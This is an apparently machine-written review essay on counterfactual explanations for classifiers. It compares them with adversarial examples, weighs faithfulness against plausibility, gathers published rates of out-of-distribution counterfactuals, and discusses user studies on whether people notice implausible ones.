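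The reasoning is that such an image may exploit a quirk of one network's weights. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* checks for this by retraining the classifier and counting how many counterfactuals also change the new copy's answer. Someone who wants to know what such networks generally learn can reasonably discard the images that fail. But a bank makes its decisions with one particular copy, and the developer responsible for it needs to see its quirks because they affect applicants.

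### What separates a counterfactual from an adversarial example

The barely altered nine would usually count as an adversarial example, and the same formula can produce both adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two are still different. He imagines a perfect classifier, which correctly classifies every input that has a correct class. It would have no adversarial examples, because no input could fool it, but one could still find counterfactuals by looking for the closest input of another class, such as a nine that resembles a particular three.

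His definitions differ in two ways:

- A counterfactual is the closest input to the query that the model classifies differently. The new classification may be right or wrong.
- An adversarial example is an input within a chosen distance of the query that the model classifies differently and wrongly. It need not be the closest.

The altered nine fits both definitions if no closer image changes the model's answer. The 22-year-old with ten years in work is harder to call an adversarial example, because a classification can only be wrong if there is a right answer, and Freiesleben notes that unrealistic inputs may not have one. Nobody can say whether an applicant who cannot exist would repay her loan. In Freiesleben's lending example of an attack, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she owns.

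Freiesleben holds that a counterfactual can identify causes because it is close to the original input. He compares the closest input with one that also changes the applicant's gender from female to male. Even if the model ignores gender, someone who sees the second input will think that gender affected the decision. The example of the 29-year-old applicant is misleading about age in the same way.

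On this account, explanations should show the closest input even if the model misclassifies it. Misclassified inputs are sometimes the most useful, because they can help people contest a decision, find a bug or make a model more robust. Freiesleben also warns against computing counterfactuals on a stand-in for the classifier, because an explanation, unlike an attack, has to be faithful to the model.

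Freiesleben wants explanations to be true to the model, as do Altmeyer and colleagues, but they would choose different inputs. Freiesleben's account favours the input just across the decision boundary, which shows what would have changed this decision, while Altmeyer and colleagues' method, ECCCo, favours an input that shows what the model has learned about the whole class. Freiesleben also says that explanations should not present entirely unrealistic scenarios, and notes that researchers often build such requirements into the measure of distance. Under such a measure, the closest counterfactual may also be the realistic one, and the disagreement is then about how to measure distance.

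### Developers and applicants

One reply to the faithfulness argument is that it describes what developers need, not what applicants need. Freiesleben imagines a postal service that pays the sender five euros whenever an error by its digit reader sends a letter to the wrong address. One set of counterfactuals shows the engineers that the system relies heavily on the lower-left line to tell a six from a five, which is sensible. An adversarial example shows that stray dots around a zero can cause the system to misread it as a five. The engineers need to know about this error even if the image looks odd.

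A loan applicant cannot act on an impossible counterfactual. Freiesleben points out that even a possible one describes only the model. An applicant might learn that she would have got the loan if her salary had been 5,000 euros higher and she had had one fewer outstanding loan. By the time she achieves both, she may be five years older, and the bank may refuse her because of her age. *Counterfactual Training* adds that applicants who follow the advice should end up with credit profiles like those of people who have repaid their loans.

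The lender has an interest in this too. In simulations in Altmeyer's thesis, people made the smallest changes that would get them accepted, and the lender then retrained its model on the results. The model's performance deteriorated, and Altmeyer expects a bank in this position to face greater credit risk. Methods that aim for plausibility tended to cause less damage. The simulations describe a worst case because they assume that everyone follows the advice exactly and that no new applicants arrive.

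A bank could therefore give its developers explanations from an unrestricted search and its customers explanations from a search among realistic cases. Altmeyer resists this division because he finds it very difficult to think of a situation that calls for advice that is plausible or easy to follow but doesn't also call for a faithful explanation of the model. He recommends that explanations be "faithful first, plausible second". Applicants do have some stake in faithfulness, since a woman who reads that she would have got the loan at 29 might wrongly suspect age discrimination.

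But a realistic counterfactual need not mislead the applicant. The bank can check that the model would approve the 29-year-old and add that only the years in work affected the decision. She then has a true statement she can use. The whitewashing argument applies when someone treats realistic explanations as evidence that the model is sound. This is mainly a danger for developers, auditors, and professionals such as doctors who must decide whether to rely on the model.

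### Can a better model remove the conflict?

Another reply is that developers should improve the model until its faithful counterfactuals are also plausible. Some theory supports this. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) proves that, for small changes to an input, a model responds relatively little to changes that leave the data manifold if and only if its gradients, the directions in which its output changes fastest, lie mostly along the manifold. A search that follows such gradients should be less likely to move away from real cases.

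The results for joint energy models fit this reply. *Counterfactual Training* tests it more directly by generating ECCCo counterfactuals for conventionally trained networks and for networks trained with a new method. This method trains the network to give counterfactuals lower scores and real cases of the target class higher ones. It also uses unfinished counterfactuals, in which no feature has changed much, as adversarial examples that the network must learn to classify correctly.

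Average implausibility fell only modestly on real tabular data, but this measure understates the gain. Real cases differ from one another, so even a perfectly realistic counterfactual has some average distance from them. A second measure compares the distribution of counterfactuals with that of real cases and is zero only if the two match. On this measure, implausibility fell by 63% on the house data and by 50% and 25% on two credit datasets. It also fell by 34% on the census data, where average distance had shown no significant change. For handwritten digits, the second measure was too uncertain to be informative.

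Training on faithful counterfactuals worked best. Training with REVISE generally produced smaller gains and was more likely to increase implausibility. This supports the case for faithfulness, since training can hardly correct faults that the counterfactuals do not reveal.

Compared with conventional training, the new method reduced the share of cases for which the search found a valid counterfactual, from 99% to 68% in the census data and from 100% to 72% in data about credit card defaults. The plausibility scores cover only valid counterfactuals, so part of the improvement in plausibility on these datasets could come from excluding difficult cases. Longer searches can find valid counterfactuals for some of these cases. Accuracy on ordinary test cases was largely unaffected, except for a substantial drop on one credit dataset. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion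 Models* notes that, for images, models that resist adversarial examples are often significantly less accurate.

The experiments therefore partly support the reply, since better training narrows the gap between faithful and plausible counterfactuals but does not close it. All of these results rely on computational measures of plausibility. Altmeyer writes that people should ideally judge the counterfactuals, but that his experiments produced millions, too many to rate.

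## How often counterfactuals fall outside the data

Keane and colleagues' warning matters most if OOD counterfactuals are common, and they report that up to 36% of the counterfactuals from some methods are OOD. This figure appears to come from an experiment that measured a different property, and only on cases chosen for being risky. More direct measurements vary widely. In one study of signals, an outlier test flagged 1% of the counterfactuals for one dataset and 43% for a companion dataset with fewer training examples.

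### Measuring distance from the data

Researchers have not agreed on a test for whether a counterfactual is OOD. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists 11 papers that measure how well counterfactuals fit the data. It divides their approaches into outlier tests and measures of distance to the training data.

Keane and colleagues recommend the local outlier factor, the test DACE uses to compare the density around a candidate with the density around its neighbours.

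Laugel and colleagues use a simple version with one neighbour. They take the nearest training case, *a*, that the classifier correctly assigns to the counterfactual's class, and calculate

*d*(*I′*, *a*) / *d*(*a*, nearest other case of the same class)

The trust score is also a ratio, but higher is better. It is the counterfactual's distance from the nearest training case outside its new class, divided by its distance from the nearest training case in that class.

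Both ratios can go badly wrong where data are scarce. Suppose a bank's files contain three approved applicants: a 31-year-old with 11 years in work, a 32-year-old with 12 and a 50-year-old with 30. They also contain two refused applicants, a 25-year-old with six years in work and a 28-year-old with eight. If the distance again divides age by 10 and years in work by 5, three possible counterfactuals score as follows:

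| Counterfactual | One-neighbour ratio (lower is better) | Trust score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 29, 10 years in work | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| Aged 22, 10 years in work | 3.67 | 0.91 |
| Aged 22, 30 years in work | 0.52 | 1.79 |

Both measures correctly rank the 29-year-old above the 22-year-old with ten years in work, but they give their best score to someone who started work eight years before she was born. Her nearest approved neighbour is the 50-year-old, at a distance of 2.8. This counts as close in the one-neighbour ratio because the 50-year-old is 5.4 from the nearest other approved applicant, and in the trust score because the nearest refused applicant is 5.0 from her. The standard trust score can first discard the most isolated training cases, but even without the 50-year-old, her trust score would be 1.09, which is still better than the score for the 22-year-old with ten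 years in work. A real bank would have more customers aged 50, so this exact mistake is unlikely, but similar ones can occur wherever the data are sparse.

A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around most of the training data and classifies anything outside it as out-of-distribution (OOD). The programmer chooses roughly what share of real cases may fall outside. If she allows 5%, it would be unremarkable for 5% of counterfactuals to fall outside too. The share of counterfactuals classified as OOD therefore means little without the same figure for real cases that the detector was not trained on.

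Van Looveren and Klaise proposed a measure called IM1, which uses two autoencoders. One has learned to reconstruct cases of the counterfactual's new class, and the other cases of the query's original class. IM1 divides the first network's reconstruction error by the second's:

IM1(*I′*) = ‖*I′* − AE_new(*I′*)‖² / (‖*I′* − AE_old(*I′*)‖² + ε)

The small number ε only prevents division by zero. A low score means that the counterfactual looks more like its new class than its old one, so a supposed 3 that still looks like a 5 gets a high score. But the score depends on the ratio of the errors, not their size. Errors of 4 and 5 give a score of 0.8, and so do errors of 40 and 50. An image that neither network can reconstruct may therefore score as well as one that both reconstruct accurately.

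Delaney and colleagues warn that it is often hard to tell whether an explanation is well grounded in the training data. The classifier's confidence is a poor guide. A digit classifier, for example, must divide 100% of its confidence among the ten digits even if the picture shows a cat, because it has no "none of these" option.

Monte Carlo dropout estimates a network's uncertainty by running the same input through it many times, switching off a different random selection of units each time, and measuring the spread of the outputs. This can reveal unfamiliar inputs that a single high-confidence prediction would hide. However, the outputs may be consistent even far from the training data. They may also vary for ordinary cases near the decision boundary, where the closest counterfactuals lie. Dropout therefore risks penalising a counterfactual for being close to the query.

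Explanatory coverage does not detect OOD counterfactuals, because its candidates are all real cases from the dataset. Keane and colleagues present coverage as a guide to how likely people are to encounter a poor explanation, but it can only serve that purpose for methods that return real cases, unless researchers extend it to artificial ones.

### The experiments on unjustified counterfactuals

Keane and colleagues credit the 36% figure to Laugel and colleagues, who published several related papers in 2019. The most likely source is an experiment by Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*. They wanted explanations to rest on something the classifier had learned from real cases rather than on an accident of its training. They argue that a doctor would find an explanation useless or even dangerous if it had no basis in existing medical cases.

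Their formal definition uses a continuous path *h* from a correctly classified training case, *h*(0) = *a*, to the counterfactual, *h*(1) = *I′*. The counterfactual is justified if at least one such path has *b*(*h*(*t*)) = *b*(*I′*) for every *t* from 0 to 1. A program cannot check infinitely many points, so in practice they look for a chain of points, each less than a small distance ε from the next.

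The first experiment measured how much of the space around each query was unjustified:

1. The program finds the nearest training case that the classifier correctly assigns to another class. It draws a ball around the query that just reaches this case.
2. It picks many random points, spread evenly through the ball, and runs the classifier on them.
3. It takes the points that the classifier assigns to the other class and groups together any that lie within ε of each other. The group that connects to the training case is justified.
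4. For the remaining groups, it widens the search to the next nearest training case of that class, then the next, adding random points each time. A group becomes justified if it joins up with one of these cases. If it stops growing first, it is unjustified.

Too few random points can miss a small pocket. If ε is too large, a chain can jump across a narrow strip of another class and make an unjustified point look justified.

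Laugel and colleagues trained each classifier on 70% of a dataset, used the rest as queries, and repeated the procedure ten times for each query. The classifier was a random forest of 200 decision trees, except in one test on Boston house prices, which used a support vector machine.

| Dataset | Queries with any unjustified points nearby | Average share of nearby other-class points that were unjustified |
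|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 41% | 0.05% |
| Half-moons (artificial data) | 37% | 7.01% |
| Boston house prices, random forest | 63% | 16.0% |
| Boston house prices, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% |
| Criminal reoffending | 81% | 26.6% |

The first column ranges from 29% to 81%, but it counts a query even if the program found only one unjustified point nearby, which a counterfactual search might never reach. The second column better indicates how large the unjustified regions were, though it describes random points and not the output of any counterfactual method. The risk also varied greatly between queries. For the reoffending data, the standard deviation was 30.8 percentage points, larger than the average.

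The choice of classifier had a large effect. On the house prices, the average risk for the support vector machine was less than half that for the random forest. According to Laugel and colleagues, logistic regression produces no unjustified counterfactuals. It divides the space with a single straight boundary, so each class is one connected region. *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) also found that the learning algorithm heavily affects the risk.

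The second experiment tested three counterfactual methods, but only on queries for which more than 25% of the nearby other-class points were unjustified. HCLS looks for the point with the highest probability of belonging to the new class within a set distance. Growing Spheres looks for the closest point of another class. LORE, which Laugel and colleagues adapted for the test, tries to change as few features as possible. They reported the share of counterfactuals that were justified, and subtracting those figures from 100% gives the unjustified share:

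| Dataset | HCLS | Growing Spheres | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 37% | 37% | 30% |
| Half-moons | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Boston house prices, support vector machine | 5% | 7% | 0% |
| Boston house prices, random forest | 14% | 16% | 0% |
| Criminal reoffending | 6% | 6% | 2% |

For these queries, a random nearby point of the other class would have been unjustified more than a quarter of the time. On the house-price and reoffending data, all three methods produced unjustified counterfactuals less often than that. Laugel and colleagues suggest that HCLS and LORE avoid some pockets because they search further from the query. They conclude that a method can gain connectedness by giving up some proximity.

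The Iris results are puzzling. A query needed a risk above 25% to enter the second experiment, but the average risk for Iris was 0.05%, with a standard deviation of 0.04%. The dataset has 150 flowers, so the test set contained at most 45. A single flower at 25% would have raised the average to at least 0.56%, about eleven times the reported figure.

Laugel and colleagues do not explain this. The Iris entry may be a fraction in a column of percentages, which would make the average 5% and the standard deviation 4%. Even then, only one or two flowers could be above 25%. They may instead have taken queries for the second experiment from outside the test set, but if they did not, the highest rates in the table could describe only one or two flowers.

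### Where the 36% figure comes from

Later papers give the figure as 36% or 30%, but neither number appears in the tables of Laugel and colleagues or in a shorter companion paper, *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*. The 30% can be derived by subtraction from the result for LORE on the Iris data. The 36% may be a mistake for the 37% of the other two methods, or it may come from the team's other work.

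If the figure comes from the Iris results, it is a poor guide to how often users would see a bad explanation. It is the highest in the table and applies only to queries that the researchers selected for their high risk. As an illustration, if a third of all queries were that risky and the rest never produced an unjustified counterfactual, a rate of 37% among the risky queries would be about 12% overall. The chance of seeing at least one bad explanation among ten would then still be about 72%.

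A counterfactual can be justified and still be OOD. In the lending example, we can start from the real applicant who is 31 and has worked for 11 years, lower the age gradually to 22, and then lower the years in work to ten. The model approves every applicant along the way, because none has worked for less than ten years. If the model was right to approve the 31-year-old, the 22-year-old is therefore justified, even though she is impossible.

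A counterfactual can also be unjustified even when it lies close to the data. A classifier may approve a small region surrounded by refused applicants. A counterfactual in this region is unjustified if no real approved applicant connects to it, yet it may closely resemble many real people. An outlier test that used the whole dataset would probably pass it, although one that used only approved applicants might not.

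The companion paper treats the two properties separately. In one test, Laugel and colleagues used a support vector machine with standard settings and scored HCLS's counterfactuals with the one-neighbour ratio. The score was at most 3 for 86.7% of the flowers and around 14 for the rest, meaning that those counterfactuals were about 14 times as far from their nearest real case as that case was from its own nearest neighbour. This 13.3% is much closer to what Keane and colleagues wanted to know, although it comes from one method and a simplified two-feature dataset.

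In the demonstration with two deliberately created pockets, 17.8% of the counterfactuals were unconnected to real cases. This is only eight flowers out of 45, so the percentage is not a precise estimate.

A method that searches further from the query may escape a pocket just outside the query's own class, but it may also leave the data altogether. For one flower in the same paper, Growing Spheres stopped close to the data, with a ratio of 0.82, while HCLS went on to a point with a ratio of 12.98.

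### Rates for signals

Delaney and colleagues measured OOD rates directly with an early version of Native Guide, their method for signals. Instead of copying a stretch of the nearest unlike neighbour into the query, this version blended the two whole signals:

*I′* = β*I* + (1 − β)*N*

Here *N* is the neighbour and β is the weight on the query. The program starts at the neighbour, where β is 0, and raises β until just before the classifier would return to its original prediction. On average, β reached 0.79, so the counterfactuals were much closer to the query than to the neighbour. A second version used dynamic time warping, which lines up similar parts of two signals before comparing them, so two heartbeats still count as close if one arrives slightly late.

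They tested both versions on 38 datasets and used the local outlier factor to decide which counterfactuals were OOD. They explained only the signals that the classifier had got wrong, on the grounds that people tend to imagine how an outcome could have been better. The selected rows below show how much the rates varied:

| Data | Training signals | OOD, simple blend | OOD, time warping |
|---|---|---|---|
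| All 38 datasets | Varies | 526 of 3,570 (15%) | 371 of 3,041 (12%) |
| Freezers, small training set | 28 | 398 of 924 (43%) | 177 of 687 (26%) |
| Freezers, regular training set | 150 | 8 of 556 (1%) | 21 of 288 (7%) |
| Heartbeats (ECGFiveDays) | 23 | 0 of 175 (0%) | 14 of 200 (7%) |
| All except the small freezer set | Varies | 128 of 2,646 (5%) | 194 of 2,354 (8%) |

The smaller freezer dataset supplied three-quarters of the OOD counterfactuals from the simple blend, and excluding it lowers the overall rate from 15% to 5%. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the cause was its small number of training signals, since the larger freezer dataset had few problems. The number of signals can't be the whole explanation, because the heartbeat dataset had even fewer and the simple blend produced no OOD counterfactuals there. The freezer signals may vary more, so 28 of them would cover less of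 the normal range.

These results also confirm that justified counterfactuals can be OOD. The classifier gave each signal the class of its nearest training example. Laugel and colleagues point out that such a classifier has no unjustified counterfactuals, because a straight line joins any point to the training example that determined its class. All 526 OOD counterfactuals from the simple blend were therefore justified.

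A counterfactual can also pass the outlier test without resembling any single real case. In a small demonstration, Delaney and colleagues classified the climates of cities from two years of weekly high temperatures. To explain why Amsterdam's climate counted as oceanic and not Mediterranean, the program blended its temperatures with Salamanca's. The blended record was 36.3 from Amsterdam's, compared with 57.6 for Salamanca's own record. No city has this blended record, but the test placed it within the distribution, as it did the counterfactuals for all 20 cities they queried. Passing the test means only that the record is not unusual compared with the others, not that a place with this weather could exist.

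Keane and colleagues' pair of signals, the OOD one at a distance of 3.88 and the genuine recording at 38.29, also comes from the Native Guide research. They label both signals as EEGs, but the Native Guide paper they credit used no EEG data. Its matching pair comes from ECG200, a dataset of heartbeats, so the signals are almost certainly heart recordings.

The example also shows why a total distance can miss a spike. Each recording in ECG200 has 96 readings. A total change of 3.88 could mean that every reading moved by about 0.04, which nobody would notice, or that a single reading moved by 3.88, which produces an abrupt peak. The one-class support vector machine can distinguish these cases because it uses the whole pattern of readings.

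This pair is an illustration and doesn't show how often the Wachter method fails. Schlegel and Seidl compare methods more broadly in their 2026 survey of methods for signals. They rate realism as low to medium for methods that search the input space directly, as Wachter's does, and medium to high for evolutionary methods, which repeatedly alter and select candidates. They rate it as high for methods that adapt real cases, replace whole segments or search a generative model's codes.

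Schlegel and Seidl base these ratings on published results and their own analysis of how the methods work, so they cannot be converted into percentages. They report that unconstrained searches may change more than 70% of the points in a signal, while evolutionary methods change as few as 10%. But changing few points does not guarantee realism, as the heartbeat with a spike shows. They add that some studies never measure plausibility and the rest lack a common measure, which makes results hard to compare across papers.

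### Why a general rate is hard to give

The published results are difficult to combine into one rate because the studies ran different tests. Keane and colleagues found that only 40 of the 100 methods they surveyed came with a comparison to any other method, and some of those comparisons involved only variants of the same method. The results above cover small tabular datasets and signals, and they use different classifiers, detectors and rules for choosing queries. They do not show how often counterfactuals for images or text are OOD. They also cannot be applied to counterfactuals written by a language model, because it does not search for the smallest numerical change as these methods do.

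More recent experiments on tabular data do not necessarily fill the gap, because some report average scores instead of rates. Altmeyer and colleagues, for instance, measure implausibility as an average distance from real cases. An average distance of 1 could mean that every counterfactual is slightly unusual, or that nine in ten match real cases exactly and the tenth is 10 away. Keane and colleagues' argument is about the second situation, in which a method usually works well but occasionally returns something absurd.

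A high rate of OOD counterfactuals is not always a fault. Keshtmand and colleagues deliberately generate them to explain why a model classified an input as OOD. Their method, tested on artificial, tabular and image data, changes the input until it moves from one OOD category to another. An outlier test would count these counterfactuals as failures even when they work as intended.

A developer who wants to know how often her system returns OOD counterfactuals would need to run a detector on the counterfactuals it returns for its users' actual queries, and on real cases the detector has not seen. If the detector flagged 6% of the counterfactuals and 5% of the real cases, the counterfactual method would be adding little to the ordinary rate of unusual cases. If it flagged 6% and 0.1%, the method would account for most of the flagged counterfactuals.

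## Whether people notice implausible counterfactuals

Keane and colleagues' warning also depends on whether people notice OOD counterfactuals. In the most direct tests, people see counterfactuals mixed with real cases and judge how real each one looks.

### Rating houses for realism

In *Capturing Users' Reality*, Förster, Hühn and colleagues (2021) tested a method that looks for counterfactuals close to the query but in dense regions of the data. They compared it with the Wachter method, adapted to handle categories such as heating type. The classifier sorted German houses into eight price ranges. One query was a house from 1958 that needed renovation and fell between 200,000 and 350,000 euros. The density method's counterfactual, which the classifier placed between 600,000 and 800,000 euros, was a well-kept house with floor heating, slightly more living space and two more parking spaces.

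In an online survey, 46 students each rated ten houses from 0 to 3 for how real and how typical they seemed. All the houses were near the students' university, so the students knew the local market to some extent. The houses came from four groups: counterfactuals from each of the two methods, real houses, and random houses made by drawing each feature separately from the data. Each feature of a random house was ordinary, but the combination might not be, as with the 19-year-old who has spent 25 years in one job.

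| Source of the houses | Average realism (0–3) | Average typicality (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Real houses | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Density method | 1.78 | 1.32 |
| Adapted Wachter method | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| Random combinations | 1.06 | 0.82 |

The students rated the density method's houses significantly more realistic and more typical than the Wachter method's, and the Wachter method's significantly more so than the random ones. People can therefore notice, on average, when features do not fit together, but the differences were modest. The effect size for realism between the density and Wachter methods was 0.59. If this is the usual effect size for such a test, a house from the density method would get the higher rating 59% of the time, counting ties as half. No difference would give 50%.

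The density method's house had the higher estimated density in 98% of pairs, and the median ratio was about 549 to 1, yet the students' realism ratings differed by only 0.28 points. Large ratios arise easily when a formula multiplies over many features, since a factor of about 1.6 for each of the 13 features would be enough. The students did not find the Wachter method's houses absurd, though a developer who saw only the density scores might have expected them to.

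The students were also unsure about real houses, which scored only 1.70 out of 3. The Wachter method's houses scored 0.20 lower, but Förster and colleagues report no test of that difference, so their study doesn't establish that people can tell the method's counterfactuals from real cases.

In *User-centric explainable AI* (Förster, Hühn and colleagues, 2022), people again found the team's counterfactuals more realistic, typical and feasible than those of existing methods. An earlier study by the team with 164 participants, *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Förster, Klier and colleagues, 2020), found that the three decisive qualities in an explanation were coherence, concreteness and relevance. A coherent explanation fits what the person already believes, so people evidently care about something like plausibility when they can perceive it.

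### Finding the generated image

Images allow a stricter test because people can try to pick out the counterfactual from real pictures. Ilanchezian and colleagues showed people sets of three retinal images, two real and one counterfactual, and asked which one a program had generated. The results cover six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers who worked with eye images. All three images in a set had the same diagnosis, so participants could not use signs of disease to identify the counterfactual. They had 20 seconds to view each set, and guessing would be correct a third of the time.

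Half of the 80 sets contained a counterfactual from the diffusion method, and the other half contained one from an older method that uses an adversarially trained classifier to guide direct changes to the pixels. Participants identified 36% of the diffusion counterfactuals, which is close to chance. Ophthalmologists identified 90% of the older method's counterfactuals, and AI researchers identified 81%.

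These percentages include lucky guesses. If people recognise a share *d* of the counterfactuals and guess at random on the rest, they will be right *d* + (1 − *d*)/3 of the time. Solving for *d* gives a rough estimate of how many they recognised:

| Counterfactuals | Who judged them | Correct answers | Estimated share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, diffusion method | Everyone | 36% | 4% |
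| Photographs, older method | Ophthalmologists | 90% | 86% |
| Photographs, older method | AI researchers | 81% | 71% |
| Healthy cross-sectional scans, diffusion method | Ophthalmologists | 67% | 50% |

The 95% confidence interval for the diffusion photographs runs from 32% to 41% correct, so participants may have recognised anywhere from none to 12% of them. The older method left visible faults, such as waves around the signs of disease. Participants spotted the diffusion method's healthy retinas more easily than its diseased ones. Removing signs of disease seemed to smooth the image and sometimes left traces.

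The last row comes from a separate test with cross-sectional scans, in which the diffusion method made every counterfactual. Ophthalmologists beat chance for healthy scans and for all three diseases. They did best on healthy scans, which the method had made from diseased ones. It filled cavities in the tissue with the right texture but did not restore the layers to normal thickness. A specialist would look for abnormal thickness, and the AI researchers did significantly worse on the scans overall.

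Some of the raters had co-written the paper. The researchers excluded photographs if the classifier had misclassified the original or gave the counterfactual's new class a probability of 50% or less. The results therefore describe successful counterfactuals, and people might spot less successful ones more easily.

More recently, Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, used a diffusion model to replace suspicious areas in mammograms with healthy tissue. They made the images to train classifiers rather than to explain a classifier's decisions, but the question of realism is the same. A radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated 70 of these images and 30 real healthy mammograms without knowing which were which. The altered images scored slightly lower, both overall and for the tissue inside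 the altered area.

The radiologist often gave real mammograms only two or three points out of five for realism, complaining of low contrast and unrealistic soft tissue in the original dataset. Six other radiologists rated 100 altered images, with two or three radiologists per image. Their ratings tended to fall as the altered area grew. They saw no real images, so their scores don't measure whether they could tell altered images from real ones.

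### Recognising a fake and doubting an explanation

People who receive explanations have a different task from the raters in these studies. A doctor who asks a diagnostic tool for a counterfactual image of a patient's retina already knows that the image is artificial. She has to judge whether any retina could look like that, and whether this patient's could.

A doctor might recognise an image as artificial from its smooth texture and still accept what it shows about the disease. Ilanchezian and colleagues tested the medical content separately by asking five ophthalmologists to grade 20 real photographs and 20 counterfactuals as healthy or diseased enough to refer. The ophthalmologists graded 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the counterfactuals correctly, a difference that was not significant. However, the researchers had chosen only counterfactuals that more than five participants in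 the earlier test had taken for real, so the result does not show how doctors would read less convincing ones.

In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026) also test the two tasks separately. In one study, pathologists watched images of tissue change into counterfactuals and noted which features appeared or disappeared. In another, experts judged whether images were real or synthetic without being told which were which. A counterfactual could look real to the experts even if the pathologists could not say what had changed.

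The Wachter method's barely altered nine is the extreme case. Someone rating the image for realism would probably give it the highest score because it looks like an ordinary nine. She would see the problem only after learning that the classifier labels it a seven, so realism ratings of images shown without their labels would not reveal this failure.

A loan application has no visual texture that could look fake, so a reader can object only to its content. She may think that no such applicant could exist, or that the applicant exists but makes a poor comparison with her. Förster and colleagues asked about both. After the realism ratings, they showed students pairs of houses and asked whether the houses differed in exactly the features that explained the difference in price. The density method got the higher rating in 63% of pairs, although it typically changed six features and the Wachter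 method only three. This is weak evidence (p < 0.1) that people will accept a longer list of changes if the result makes sense.

Studies of counterfactual text often combine realism and actionability in a single rating. *iFlip* (2026), which uses a language model to rewrite texts until a classifier changes its answer, asked people to rate counterfactual news items for "feasibility", defined as being practical, realistic and actionable. A news story can be realistic without being actionable, so a low score would be hard to interpret. With three people rating ten items, the study is also too small to show how readily readers notice implausible text.

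### Do people's ratings follow the formulas?

If people noticed what the detectors measure, their ratings should rise and fall with the computed scores. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* with 167 people and 85 counterfactuals. The counterfactuals concerned whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese a person was, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each participant saw 12 counterfactuals as tables with the changed features highlighted, and rated whether each was plausible, understandable, accurate, detailed enough and satisfying.

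Liedeker and colleagues averaged the five answers into one score for each counterfactual and compared it with seven computed measures. Distance from the five nearest training cases, the measure closest to an OOD test, had a correlation of less than 0.1 with people's scores. The trust score had the highest correlation, 0.31, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation. Combining measures helped little. Even the best of 127 combinations explained only a third of the variation in satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, and most of the models tried across the study predicted worse than using the average rating.

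The pooled figures don't show how the datasets differed. For mushrooms, distance from the training data was among several measures with moderate to strong correlations with people's satisfaction. For heart disease, no measure correlated significantly with any rating. The direction of these relationships is uncertain because the paper describes a scale on which 1 is the most favourable answer and 4 the least, but treats higher scores as approval without saying whether it reversed the scale. The strength of the correlations is therefore more informative than their sign.

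Two features of the study could make the match look worse than it is. All 85 counterfactuals came from Van Looveren and Klaise's method, which steers the search toward typical members of the new class, so few may have been OOD enough for people to notice. Consistent with this, average plausibility ratings varied little between counterfactuals, with a standard deviation of 0.28 on a four-point scale. The study also had too few counterfactuals per dataset to reliably detect small or moderate correlations.

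The answers to the five questions were also correlated, with a single underlying factor accounting for 74% of their variation. People who found an explanation satisfying usually called it plausible too. Someone who rates an explanation as implausible may therefore mean that what it describes could not happen, or only that they dislike it.

### Inconsistencies in the Alien Zoo

The survey that followed the Alien Zoo game offers weaker evidence. It asked players whether they had found inconsistencies in the explanations. Average agreement was 2.68 among those who saw the closest diets and 2.85 among those who saw diets from the training data (p = 0.48). More than half of each group reported no inconsistencies.

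Delaney and colleagues accurately describe this experiment as finding no evidence that people could distinguish the two kinds of counterfactual, but players had little chance to do so. Each player saw only one kind, so they could not compare the two, and no combination of plants was unusual in the game. An explanation can also be implausible but consistent, as it would be if the bank told every young applicant that she needed ten years of work experience.

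The comparison is also imprecise. Kuhl and colleagues' standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −0.3 to 0.7 points, so the plausible group could have found its explanations noticeably more inconsistent or slightly less inconsistent. Kuhl and colleagues made no prediction about this question and treated it as exploratory.

### What people draw for themselves

Delaney and colleagues tested this less directly by asking people to make counterfactuals. They gave 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a classifier had mislabeled. For each digit, they told the students the classifier's label and the correct one, and asked them to edit the image to help the classifier label it correctly. They also told half of the students to make the smallest possible changes. In a pilot study, five people did the same for 30 misclassified doodles of things such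 as bicycles, mushrooms and pizzas.

The researchers then ran four methods on the same images: the Wachter method, CEM, Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method, and REVISE. People made larger edits to the digits than every method except REVISE. Students who had to keep their changes small edited less, but still more than those three methods. When the classifier misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, people drew rotor blades on it, while the methods that returned an image made almost invisible changes to a few pixels. People's edited images were also closer to typical members of the correct class, as measured by how similarly the classifier would learn from them.

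Nobody in the study judged a counterfactual, so it cannot show whether people find the methods' images strange. They may well, since their own counterfactuals are so different, but drawing an image and recognising a good one are different skills. The instructions could also have encouraged bold edits, since a student who wants to be sure that a program reads a five correctly has good reason to draw an obvious five. The experiment therefore doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that people "prefer" prototypical explanations.

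The researchers averaged all the students' versions of each digit into one image before comparing it with the methods' output, which also affects the results. The average image cannot be further from the original than the individual drawings are on average, so averaging may understate the size of people's edits. But it also cancels out individual quirks, which could make the image look more typical of its class than any student's drawing.

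The OOD measures gave conflicting answers about which images fitted the data best. For the digits, three of them scored as follows:

| Source of the counterfactuals | Average confidence under dropout (higher is better) | Local outlier factor, centred on zero (higher is better) | IM1 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter method | 0.62 | 0.04 | 1.01 |
| CEM | 0.59 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Prototype method | 0.66 | 0.08 | 1.01 |
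| REVISE | 0.33 | 0.32 | 1.04 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.98 |

REVISE had by far the best local outlier factor and by far the worst confidence under dropout. Human drawings had the best confidence, but their outlier factor was barely above the Wachter method's. Whether a developer would choose REVISE over human drawings therefore depends on which measure they use.

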